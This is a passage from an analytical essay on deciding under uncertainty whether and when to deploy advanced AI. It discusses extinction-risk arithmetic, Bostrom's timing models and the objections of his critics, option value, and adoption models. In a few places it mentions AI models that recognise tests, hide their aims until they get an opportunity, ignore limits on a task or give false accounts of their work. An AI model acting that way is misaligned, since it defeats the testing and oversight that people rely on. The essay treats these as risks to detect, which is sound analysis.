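Now suppose nobody knows how dangerous this kind of system is, and it is equally likely that every release is harmless or that every release carries a 10% risk. The average risk of a single release is still 5%. But the chance of surviving all ten releases is 100% in the harmless case and 34.9% in the dangerous one. These average 67.4%, so greater uncertainty about the hazard has improved the odds of survival.

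The reason is that humanity can only go extinct once. In the dangerous case, much of the risk comes from later releases, which could do no further harm if a catastrophe had already happened, as it often would have. Each safe release also makes the harmless case more likely, which lowers the average risk of the next release. Over a hundred releases, the chance of survival is about 0.6% with a known risk of 5% per release, and about 50% with the uncertain risk.

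The effect disappears if people can recover from the harm. Ten releases with a 5% chance each of a serious break-in lead to half a break-in on average, and so do ten releases with an even chance that the risk is 0% or 10% for all of them. The effect also disappears if each release has its own hazard, set independently at 0% or 10% with even odds, because survival is then 59.9% again. Real AI models fall between the shared and separate cases. The same few companies build them with similar methods, which suggests a shared hazard, but each generation is more capable than the last, so ten safe releases of weaker models are only limited evidence about the eleventh.

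The first release still carries a 5% risk under either assumption, so a developer with only one system to consider has no reason to be reassured.

### When the reasoning behind an estimate may be wrong

So far the average has stayed the same while the uncertainty grew. Doubts about the reasoning behind an estimate can change the average itself. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving the probability *if the calculation is sound*. The full probability is:

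P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed)

In their example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's argument has only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance of catastrophe from a flawed argument. That is about a thousand times the report's estimate, so almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

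One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance that an argument has a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though they know that a patient's life may depend on the calculation. Ord and colleagues were responding to worries that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies their argument to the courts. It describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which are so small that the only question worth discussing is whether someone has made a mistake.

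Estimates for AI are much less extreme, but the formula still changes them. Suppose a safety team puts the risk of catastrophe at 1%, but there is a 20% chance that its reasoning is flawed, in which case the risk is 20%. The total risk is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20%, or 4.8%, almost five times the original estimate. Now suppose a pessimist puts the risk at 90%, with the other two numbers unchanged. Her total is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20%, or 76%, down from 90%.

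So doubt about the reasoning pulls both estimates towards the figure people would use without that reasoning. Ord and colleagues say that allowing for error raises the estimate only because they are discussing arguments for *very low* probabilities, where almost any other figure would be higher. A 1% estimate isn't low enough to guarantee that. If the risk when the reasoning is flawed were 0.1% instead of 20%, the total would be 0.82%, slightly below the safety team's original 1%.

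This makes the fallback figure the main point of disagreement. To raise the team's 1% above the 10% threshold in the simple example, the risk in the flawed case would have to be at least 46%. Someone who thinks advanced AI is dangerous unless shown otherwise might accept that figure, but someone who thinks of AI as an ordinary technology would not, and the formula can't determine which of them is right.

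Developers can reduce the problem by using several independent arguments. If two such arguments support the 1% figure, each with a 20% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 4%, and the total falls to about 1.8%. But independence is hard to achieve. A clean record in simulated scenarios and a clean record in outside evaluations may seem independent, but both could be misleading if the model recognises tests.

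A person asked for her p(doom) may already have allowed for the chance that her reasoning is wrong, which a calculation in a report cannot fully do. If Alexander reached his 33% after considering that his arguments might be wrong, applying the correction formula to it would count that doubt twice.

### Fat tails and unbounded loss

A distribution has a *fat tail* if extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they become more extreme. The economist Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) showed that ignorance can produce a fat tail where there didn't seem to be one. A bell curve has thin tails if its standard deviation is known. But people have to estimate the standard deviation from a limited number of observations, and it might be larger than they think. Allowing for that turns the bell curve into a similar shape with much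 fatter tails. More data makes the tails thinner, but no finite amount makes them thin, because extreme events hardly ever appear in the data.

Weitzman then combined the fat tail with a standard economic assumption about how much people suffer as they become poorer. On that assumption, an extra unit of consumption becomes exponentially more valuable as the disaster gets more severe, while the probability of the disaster falls much more slowly, so the rising value outweighs the falling probability. The result, which he called the "dismal theorem", is that the amount society should give up today to secure one extra unit of future consumption grows without limit as the worst-case loss does.

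Whether total expected harm is finite depends on how quickly probability falls as severity rises. Suppose disasters are ranked by severity, and each step up the ranking is ten times as harmful and one fifth as likely as the step below. Each step then adds twice as much expected harm as the one before, so the total grows without limit. If each step were one twentieth as likely instead, it would add half as much as the one before, and the total would approach a finite number.

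William Nordhaus, whose models shaped the economics of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of distribution, but that the theorem holds only under limited conditions that many uncertain situations do not meet. Nordhaus (2010) says it requires both fat tails and strong risk aversion. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck accepts that the climate distributions are probably fat-tailed, and that the usual assumptions would then imply that society should give up nearly all of its income to cut emissions. He blames the assumption that the value of an extra unit of consumption can rise without limit, which makes little sense to him.

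Weitzman anticipated this, and his original paper puts a floor under consumption to represent the end of civilisation. This removes the infinity, but the answer then depends heavily on where the floor is. The simplified version has the same problem. If the ranking stops after ten steps because the tenth is extinction, the total is finite, but about half of it comes from the tenth step, so moving the cap by one step roughly doubles or halves the total. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman added that he cared far more about the basic ideas than about the particular mathematics. He also pointed out that the standard models take a damage curve fitted to mild warming and extend it to extreme temperatures, for no better reason than familiarity.

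Weitzman's more modest point seems to survive the criticism. *Testing the dismal theorem* later checked three widely used climate-economy models' estimates of the damage done by carbon emissions. Two of the models did not support the theorem, and the third supported it only when it gave a lot of weight to the distant future. A pooled analysis of published estimates gave the theorem qualified support.

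For AI, the cap on losses is extinction, or something worse for those who think some futures would be worse than none. The cap is fairly definite if only people alive today count, but many orders of magnitude higher if all the generations that might have followed count too, and expected harm then depends almost entirely on how they are valued. Expected harm is finite either way, so the theorem doesn't show that no benefit could ever justify the risk. In the simple example, catastrophe is worth 0 and nothing is worse, so a fat tail matters only if it changes the probability of catastrophe.

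## Asymmetric losses and the cost of holding off

A simpler argument for caution doesn't depend on fat tails. Catastrophe is far worse than delay, and people can later recover what they lose by delaying, so even a small probability of catastrophe justifies delay. A family reasons this way when it turns back on the way to the airport to check the gas hob, because a fire would be far worse than losing ten minutes. If the loss from catastrophe is 1,000 times the loss from delay, the threshold formula gives a break-even probability of 0.1%.

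The argument also depends on delay making catastrophe less likely, a premise that its supporters often leave unstated. Delay is pointless if nobody can use the time to reduce the risk.

### The people who die in the meantime

Few people would deny that extinction is worse than a year's delay, but it is much less clear that people can make up for the delay later. Roughly 62 million people die each year. If superintelligence would eventually cure most of what kills them, a year's delay would mean tens of millions more deaths, which no later cure could reverse. This holds even if the cures take a decade to develop after launch, because they would still arrive a year later than they otherwise would have.

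Extinction would kill everyone alive, more than eight billion people. If only those people count, and every death counts equally, a year's delay is about three quarters of 1% as bad as extinction. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about three quarters of a percentage point. Someone who expects a year of safety research to cut the risk from 10% to 9% should therefore want the delay, but someone who expects a cut from 1% to 0.9% should not.

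### Bostrom's surgery analogy

Bostrom's 2026 working paper is the most detailed challenge to the idea that delay does little harm. He compares developing AI to heart surgery instead of the more popular Russian roulette, in which a player who puts the gun down walks away healthy.

His simplest model, the go/no-go model, compares launching at once with never launching, and its 97% threshold depends on two estimates of remaining life expectancy. He estimates 40 years without superintelligence by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73. He estimates 1,400 years after a successful launch by assuming that everyone permanently has the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year.

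If success adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing turns out to be incurable, the comparison is 60 years against 40 and the threshold falls to 33%. Bostrom also considers the case where each year after success is twice as good as a year now, which raises the two thresholds to 98.6% and 66.7%.

Replacing 1,400 years with a million would barely change the first threshold, which is already close to 100%. The threshold depends much more on whether superintelligence would stop ageing, and whether anything else would. One reader of Bostrom's post of the paper on the forum LessWrong complained that he gives no probability that medicine will stop ageing without superintelligence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that people alive today will reach 1,400 years anyway. Life expectancy without superintelligence is then 0.2 × 1,400 + 0.8 × 40, or 312 years, and the threshold falls from 97% to 78%. That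 is still very high, but waiting is now a serious alternative to launching at once. Bostrom agrees that better longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer.

Bostrom notes that the probability of catastrophe in the model could instead stand for the expected fraction of people who die at launch. With the 97% threshold, the model would then favour a launch that is *certain* to kill 96% of people, as long as the other 4% get 1,400 years each. Most people would find that monstrous. A 96% chance of killing everybody is arguably worse, because in the first case the survivors could at least have children and rebuild. The model ranks the two launches equally because it leaves out the survivors' ability to do so.

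### How long to wait

Most people who favour caution want to wait, not to give up superintelligence for ever. Bostrom's timing model therefore lets the launch happen at any date. Until then, everyone has a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year (1 in 40), while safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. The aim is to maximise:

years lived before launch + chance of surviving until launch × chance that the launch succeeds × 1,400

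Suppose the risk starts at 50% and research removes a tenth of it each year. In the first year this gains about 5 percentage points of safety, which is well worth a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. But each year's gain is smaller than the last. Once the risk is down to about 19%, another year gains about 2 percentage points of safety and loses about as much through deaths, so it is time to launch. In general, the best moment comes when the risk has fallen to:

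(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before launch and after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk (about 0.105 if it removes a tenth of the risk each year). The starting risk doesn't appear in the formula, so a more dangerous system takes longer to reach the launch point, but the launch point is the same. The launch point depends heavily on the speed of research. It is about 69% if research removes 1% of the risk each year and about 3% if it removes half.

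The table gives some of Bostrom's results.

| Risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
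| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A LessWrong commenter spotted the error, and the formula confirms the correction.)

Waits are longest when research progresses fairly slowly. If research achieves nothing, there is no point in waiting for it, and if it is very fast, the wait is short.

The model overstates the harm from short delays, however. A constant annual death rate of 2.5% gives the right average remaining lifespan, 40 years, but it implies about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today are fairly young and would otherwise die decades from now. With the real death rate of just under 0.8%, the same formula puts the launch point at a risk of roughly 6% instead of 19%. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait increases from eight months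 to around ten years, even allowing for a rising death rate as today's population ages. So someone can accept all of Bostrom's values and still want a much longer delay than the one in his table.

In a more elaborate model, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study. For the first 0.3 years it removes risk at a rate of 70% a year, then at 25% for a year, and then much more slowly. In one scenario, an initial risk of 20% justifies waiting 1.3 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 10%. When he also lets the decision maker choose how quickly to develop the system, it is often best to hurry through development and pause just before deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This conclusion relies on the assumed burst of safety progress once the system is finished, which is plausible but has not yet been observed.

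### Impatience, risk aversion and age

A 3% discount rate means valuing each future year about 3% less than the one before it. Bostrom uses it to represent pure impatience, because the model already accounts for the chance of dying first. In the go/no-go model, discounting shrinks the 1,400 years to the equivalent of about 33 undiscounted years and the 40 years to about 18, so the threshold falls from 97% to about 44%.

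Discounting also lengthens the waits. If research removes 1% of the risk each year and the initial risk is 50%, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years. At an initial risk of 95%, the wait is 93 years. Bostrom concludes that discounting rarely leads to very long delays unless the rate is quite high. This is true when safety progress is 10% a year or faster, but when progress is slow, even his medium discount rate of 3% is enough to delay the launch beyond the lifetimes of most people now alive. Some of this reverses if life after success is also twice as good, and at an initial risk of 50% launching at once is again the best choice.

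Many people also value extra years of life less when they already expect a lot of them. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubles their remaining life or ends it immediately. Bostrom models this with a gentle curve based on health economics research. On its own, it would lower the 97% threshold only to about 93%.

People alive today also have conflicting interests. With safety progress of 10% a year, someone with a 10% chance of dying in the next year, such as a very old person, gains from a launch once the risk falls to about 48%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so for now she loses no life expectancy by waiting. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the comfortable and secure. He argues that if policy gives extra weight to the worst off, the best launch date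 is earlier. He considers the opposing view that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more, but thinks its supporters confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it.

### Objections from critics

Bostrom acknowledges that his working paper is version 1.0, that it considers only people who already exist, and that it does not by itself support any particular policy.

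In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that these disclaimers let Bostrom make a reckless case and then disown it when challenged. He wants Bostrom to take responsibility for publishing this analysis first and leaving the effects on future generations to later work that may never appear. Jan Kulveit predicted on LessWrong that people would quote the paper as vague support for acceleration. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) provided a little evidence for this in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, where he summarised the paper under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". He did add that slowing down might make sense at the very end.

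Even a critic who accepts all the paper's disclaimers could object to how it measures people's interests. Häggström points out that it mostly counts how long and how well people live and leaves out much of what they want. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, let alone a 20% or 95% risk. He has no survey to support this, and people often give inconsistent answers to questions about small probabilities. Still, anyone who wants to impose a 95% risk on people for their own good should at least find out whether they want it.

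The objection about consent is that a heart patient decides for himself whether to have the operation, whereas a launch would put everyone at risk at once. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. Kulveit complained that the analysis leaves the decision to a utilitarian planner instead of the patient. Bostrom replied that a patient can use an analysis of the trade-offs without giving up the decision, and that the same analysis could inform whoever ends up deciding about AI. He also expects the actual process to be less than fully legitimate, whatever anyone writes. His reply reasonably defends doing the calculation, but it doesn't show that a developer may act on the result without asking anyone.

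Oliver Habryka objected on LessWrong that the paper ignores everyone not yet born. He compared its outlook to that of a person who doesn't mind killing others to stay alive. He also asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. Suppose medieval alchemists had offered a potion with a 4% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 96% chance of killing them all. The potion gives an expected 56 years of life, more than most people then had left, so the go/no-go model favours drinking it. If they had drunk it, the people alive today would probably never have existed.

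Bostrom answered that he does not endorse this outlook all things considered, but treats it as one part of a more complicated ethical view, and that he has explored the opposite outlook in earlier papers. He added that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Habryka accepted that, but replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether there are any. Another commenter cited a survey in which people asked directly did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. This counts against the idea that the public puts enormous weight on the distant future, but Habryka's argument requires only that the public put some weight on it.

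Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents would delay AI for their grandchildren's sake, while those grandchildren would hurry it for their grandparents' sake. This argument doesn't apply to concern for future generations, because people who don't exist yet have no wishes about the survival of people alive now.

### Counting future generations

Bostrom's own paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003) reaches almost the opposite conclusion by counting everyone who might ever live. Bostrom now summarises it as showing that even very long delays in technology can in theory be best if they lower existential risk. The Effective Altruism Forum post *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* opposes treating AI differently from ordinary policy questions, and describes Bostrom's paper as the intellectual foundation for doing so.

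To illustrate the reasoning with round numbers, suppose civilisation could flourish for a billion years and every year counts equally. A delay of 100 years loses one ten-millionth of the total. If the delay would remove the risk of extinction, it is worthwhile whenever that risk is above 0.00001%, whereas the threshold in the go/no-go model is 97%. Even if delaying lowers the risk by only one percentage point, a delay of up to ten million years would be worthwhile.

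Nobody can wait that long safely, because nuclear war, engineered diseases or something else might end civilisation first. A 2021 model by Damon Binder, which Bostrom also summarises, compares these background dangers with the danger of launching the AI. Waiting stops being worthwhile when another year of safety research lowers the AI risk by no more than the risk that the other dangers add over that year. Suppose the other dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, and research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year. It is then best to launch when the AI risk has fallen to just under 1%, which takes about 29 years if it starts at 20%.

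This calculation has the same structure as Bostrom's timing model, but a different hazard makes waiting risky. For people alive today the hazard is their own death, and for humanity as a whole it is extinction. An individual is much more likely to die in any given period than humanity is to go extinct, so the calculation for humanity allows a much longer wait.

Even modest concern for future generations delays the launch in Bostrom's model. A commenter on his post re-ran the timing model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy to help future generations. With an initial risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the launch moved from eight months away to 11 years away. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, but the risk of extinction at launch fell from about 19% to about 6%. The wait grew by at least four years in every case in Bostrom's table. The 10% figure is arbitrary,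 and the commenter called the method crude, but the result shows that the short waits depend strongly on giving future people no weight.

Giving future lives full weight also causes problems. In 2013, Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. His calculation assumes at least 10¹⁶ future lives, and it could justify nearly any sacrifice by people alive now for a reduction in risk too small to measure. Häggström recalls feeling extremely uneasy about politicians taking that calculation literally, and says the same worry applies even more strongly to the new paper. Someone can reject both extremes and still think extinction is much worse than the deaths of everyone alive.

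### Richer lives and longer lives

Superintelligence might also make people much richer, but the value of that extra wealth depends on *diminishing marginal utility*, the tendency of extra money to matter less to people who already have more. A £1,000 bonus, for example, would matter much more to a cleaner than to a billionaire.

In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), the economist Charles Jones models a planner who chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the best length of time depends heavily on how fast marginal utility diminishes, and the tolerable risk is much greater if AI also reduces mortality.

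A one-off version of the gamble shows why. Let being dead be worth 0 and an ordinary year of life today be worth 6. These numbers and the benefits in the table are invented, not taken from Jones. If utility diminishes slowly (a logarithmic curve), every tenfold rise in income adds 2.3 to the value of a year. If it diminishes faster (a curvature of 2), a tenfold rise adds 0.9, and no rise can add more than 1. With a curvature of 3, the limit is 0.5. The highest tolerable risk of extinction is 1 minus the ratio of the value of a year now to its value after success.

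| Benefit of success | Logarithmic | Curvature 2 | Curvature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the income | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| Unlimited income | Almost 100% | 14% | 8% |
| Ten times the income and twice the lifespan | 64% | 57% | 54% |

If AI only makes people richer, the tolerable risk depends heavily on the curve. On the steeper curves, a person should refuse a 15% risk of extinction even in exchange for unlimited wealth, because she already has most of what money can do for her. Longer life, by contrast, gives her more years of meals, friends and everything else, not just more luxury in years that were already comfortable. Doubling the lifespan therefore doubles the value of success on every curve, and the tolerable risk is above 50% on all three.

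Any argument for going ahead should therefore treat growth and longevity separately. A developer who promises only prosperity can't use the 97% threshold, because nearly all of the gain in that model comes from ending ageing. Someone who thinks later centuries of life would be worth much less than the early decades should set the tolerable risk lower still. The table also leaves out future generations, and counting their loss would reduce every figure in it.

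### Whether a delay makes AI safer

All of these waiting times depend on safety improving in the meantime. If it doesn't, then in the timing model, launching at once is the better choice at any initial risk below 97%, and even someone who cares about the distant future gains nothing by taking the same risk later.

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause could backfire. Development might move to less scrupulous companies or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances in a dangerous leap when the pause ends. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless and leave people less willing to pause later, when it would be useful. Most of these are plausible, but he gives no probabilities, so the list shows only that a pause could do harm. He is more favourable to a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, because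 such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any such lead is currently only a few months.

A temporary pause might also become permanent. People alive today would then lose their chance of a much longer life. On the view that counts future generations, a permanent pause could also be an unrecoverable loss if it kept humanity from achieving most of what it could have. "Astronomical Waste" therefore supports waiting for superintelligence, but not giving it up for good.

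The asymmetry between catastrophe and delay thus depends on whose losses count and how much waiting is worth. Uncertainty alone does not create it. With an initial risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best wait is eight months in Bostrom's model, around ten years with realistic death rates, and about 29 years if only the survival of civilisation matters. Someone less sure of the 20% might instead assume an even chance that the risk is 0% or 40%, but all three waits would stay the same unless people could find out during the delay which was true.

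## Irreversibility and the value of learning first

The developer in Bostrom's timing model waits because research lowers the risk in the meantime. She could also wait in order to learn how large the risk was to begin with. A couple considering a move abroad can rent out their house for a year instead of selling it. The year won't improve the new country, but they will learn whether they like it while they can still go home.

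### Waiting for one period

In the simple example, proceeding at a 5% risk is worth 0.95 and holding off is worth 0.9. Here, holding off means never deploying the system, and a third option is to wait one period before deciding, which reduces the value by 0.02. The 0.02 has to cover everything lost in that period, including any deaths that an earlier launch would have prevented.

Suppose the developer learns the truth while she waits. There is a 95% chance that the system turns out to be safe, in which case she deploys it and ends up with 1 − 0.02, or 0.98. There is a 5% chance that it turns out to be dangerous, in which case she never deploys it and ends up with 0.9 − 0.02, or 0.88. Altogether:

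value of waiting and learning = 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.88 = 0.975

So waiting is better than deploying now, even though deploying now is better than never deploying. If she learns nothing, she will deploy after the wait at the same 5% risk, which is worth 0.95 − 0.02, or 0.93. The *quasi-option value* is the extra value of waiting that comes from being able to use what she learns in the meantime. Here it is 0.975 − 0.93, or 0.045, which is the 5% chance of bad news times the 0.9 she saves by acting on it.

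Quasi-option value measures what learning is worth to someone who waits. The net value of waiting, a measure common in work on business investment, is only 0.025 here (0.975 against 0.95) because waiting itself reduces the payoff by 0.02. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how the two measures are related. Anyone arguing for a pause needs the net value to be positive.

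The table repeats the calculation for other levels of risk.

| Risk | Deploy now | Never deploy | Wait and learn | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.979 | 0.009 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.975 | 0.045 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Waiting is best at any risk between about 2% and 80%. The information is worth most at 10%, the old threshold, where the developer is most undecided. At 30%, she would abandon the system for good if she couldn't wait, so the prospect of learning can also be a reason not to abandon a system that looks dangerous.

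These figures assume a perfect test. If the test catches only some dangerous systems but never raises a false alarm, it must catch at least 44% of them to make waiting worthwhile at a 5% risk. That may be hard to achieve if the most dangerous systems are the best at recognising when they are being tested.

An imperfect test doesn't justify waiting forever, either. With a test that catches 60% of dangerous systems, waiting is the best option only when the risk is between about 3.7% and 17%, so the developer facing a 5% risk should run it. If the system passes, the risk falls to about 2%, which is below that range, and she should deploy rather than wait for another test of the same quality.

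### The result from environmental economics

Economists first worked out the value of learning before an irreversible choice by studying wilderness preservation. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that people can build on but cannot later restore. They showed that preserving it has an extra value when the decision maker recognises that she may later learn what the wilderness is worth. Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, reached a similar result in the same year.

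The developer in the example is still maximising expected value, so the result doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Her earlier comparison went wrong because it left out one of her options.

According to the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, delaying an irreversible decision under uncertainty has a benefit only if there is an opportunity to learn more in the meantime.

The case for waiting depends on the loss being irreversible. If the developer could deploy a dangerous system, notice the problem and withdraw it, losing only one period, she would end up with 0.88 in the bad case. Deploying now would then be worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.88, or 0.994, which is better than waiting.

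According to the summary of the 1974 result in Narain, Hanemann and Fisher's *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002), a decision maker in this position will delay even when waiting has a cost. That is slightly too strong, because delay is worthwhile only if the cost is small enough. At a 1% risk, for example, the developer in the table should deploy now.

### When learning favours less flexibility

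Epstein (1980) showed in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* that when a choice is all-or-nothing, the prospect of better information always favours keeping options open. Someone who has already committed herself can't use the information, so more of it can only improve the flexible option. This does not always hold when the choice is a matter of degree.

When the first choice is a matter of degree, whether better information is a reason to do more or less now depends on a condition that Epstein worked out. Suppose the decision maker does slightly more of something now, and this improves the best future she can then achieve by an amount that depends on her later beliefs. If that amount is a convex function of those beliefs, better information is a reason to do more now, and if it is concave, a reason to do less. If it is neither, the effect can go either way.

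The reason is again Jensen's inequality. Good information spreads out her later beliefs without changing their average, since some news will make her more optimistic and some less so.

In Epstein's first example of a choice about how much to do, a planner decides how much farmland to pave over for roads. An extra acre of farmland kept today is worth something later only if the planner comes to wish she had kept more, because otherwise she can pave it then. The value of the extra acre is therefore flat for some beliefs and rises for others, which makes it convex in her beliefs. This means she should pave less now if she expects to learn more.

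In Epstein's savings example, the prospect of learning can instead make a person less flexible. She divides her wealth between spending now, which she can't undo, and saving, which keeps her options open. Learning more about investment returns makes savings more useful, which is a reason to save more. But it also makes her better off in future with whatever she has saved, so she can afford to spend more today. In the model, the second effect is larger if her relative risk aversion (a standard measure of how much she dislikes proportional risks to her wealth) is above 1, and she then saves less.

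How widely to deploy an AI system is also a matter of degree, so something similar could happen. A company that expects excellent monitoring next year might take more risks this year because it expects to cope better with whatever follows. Narain and colleagues think the real exceptions are special and probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives a simpler condition, which is that learning favours flexibility if information is worth more to people who are more flexible. This condition usually seems plausible for AI, since a worrying test result is more useful to a company that can still withdraw its product.

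A bigger problem with carrying these results over is that in both Epstein's framework and the example above, information arrives over time whatever the decision maker does. Someone who can learn about a technology only by using it faces a different choice.

### Two models of AI adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses across many sectors, which the paper calls a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that have adopted it can't go back to the old one. For example, schools may be unable to stop using language models even after it becomes clear that pupils are learning less.

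In the model, there is initially a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives after 20 years on average, so each year without one slightly lowers the probability, to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. Adoption should therefore be gradual and speed up as confidence grows, starting with the least dangerous sectors. The planner in the model is risk-neutral, so all of her caution comes from the chance that adoption can't be reversed.

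Faster potential growth can justify slower adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that when a more capable technology goes wrong, it does more damage in the sectors that cannot switch back to the old one. Fast growth also makes the distant future count for more, so a delay of a few years matters less. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8%.

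These decades-long timelines depend on some strong assumptions. Both technologies start out equally good, so early adopters gain nothing at first. By the paper's formula, no sector should adopt for about 18 years in the slower case or nine in the faster one. Adoption of the faster technology starts earlier but finishes later. If the technology that improves by 2.6% a year were 20% better from the start, the first sectors would adopt after about three years, but full adoption would still take about 35.

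Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption about how people learn whether AI is harmful. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering that AI is harmful equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so nobody finds out if nobody adopts it. He calls this learning by doing, and he calls Acemoglu and Lensman's version "lab learning" because it needs no adoption.

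An invented example shows how much depends on this. Full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, but also does 4 of damage per period if AI is harmful. There is no discounting, and a laboratory finds out whether AI is harmful by the second period. An optimist puts the chance of harm at 20% and a pessimist puts it at 27%. The expected damage equals the benefit at 25%. The table gives the best level of adoption in the first period.

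| How people learn | Optimist (20%) | Pessimist (27%) |
|---|---|---|
| They don't | Full | None |
| From use, adoption reversible | Full | Full |
| From use, adoption irreversible | About two thirds | About 45% |
| In the laboratory, adoption reversible | Full | None yet |
| In the laboratory, adoption irreversible | None yet | None yet |

The pessimist adopts fully in the second row because she expects to lose only 0.08 in the first period and has a 73% chance of learning that AI is safe and gaining 1 in the second period. If she can't reverse adoption, she tries it on a smaller scale. Irreversibility makes the optimist more cautious whichever way she learns, but she holds back completely only if she can learn from a laboratory whether AI is safe.

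The two models differ in whether learning depends on adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that it doesn't, mostly for simplicity. They argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widely used, but accept that people might learn more from early use. Neither model shows which assumption is more realistic, and the answer probably differs from one harm to another.

Gans's version has two weaknesses of its own. First, learning needn't grow in proportion to use. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to one user in a thousand, a trial with 10,000 people should turn up about ten cases, whether the eventual market is a million people or a billion. Most of what there is to learn about such a harm comes from a tiny fraction of full adoption.

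Second, damage in Gans's model grows in proportion to use, so adopting at 45% limits the damage to 45% of what full adoption would cause. But if a single deployed system could cause extinction, a small rollout offers no protection, and people would discover the danger too late to act on it. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and his argument is much stronger for those.

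### Where different harms would show up

Laboratory tests work best when what is tested behaves the same way outside the laboratory. Gans mentions drugs and building codes, where people routinely test before they sell or build. He thinks tests are less informative when the harm depends on how people respond to AI, because laboratory tests can detect direct effects but not the new habits people form once everyone has the technology.

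| Where the harm would first appear | Examples |
|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | Skill at breaking into computers; ignoring limits on a task; giving a false account of work done |
| Limited release | Bad advice on unusual questions; users who trust the system too much; unexpected misuse |
| Full deployment | Job losses across an industry; general distrust of recordings and documents; institutions that can't function without AI |

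A use of AI can belong in more than one row. A trial in fifty schools could show whether pupils learn less when a chatbot helps with their essays, but not what happens to the value of exam grades once every school has the chatbot and employers have noticed.

For harms in the first row, delay with testing is clearly better than learning from the public's experience. For the second row, a limited release is a reasonable compromise, and both models allow one. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a "regulatory sandbox" that lets low-risk sectors adopt freely while high-risk sectors wait. Gans's argument is strongest for the third row, since people would learn little about those harms from a longer pause before deployment.

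A model with hidden aims fits none of the rows well. It might behave well in tests because it recognises them, and in a limited release because it has no good opportunity to act on its aims. Waiting helps only if researchers use the time to develop better ways to detect such aims, because more months of the same tests would add little.

### What OpenAI learned from its pauses

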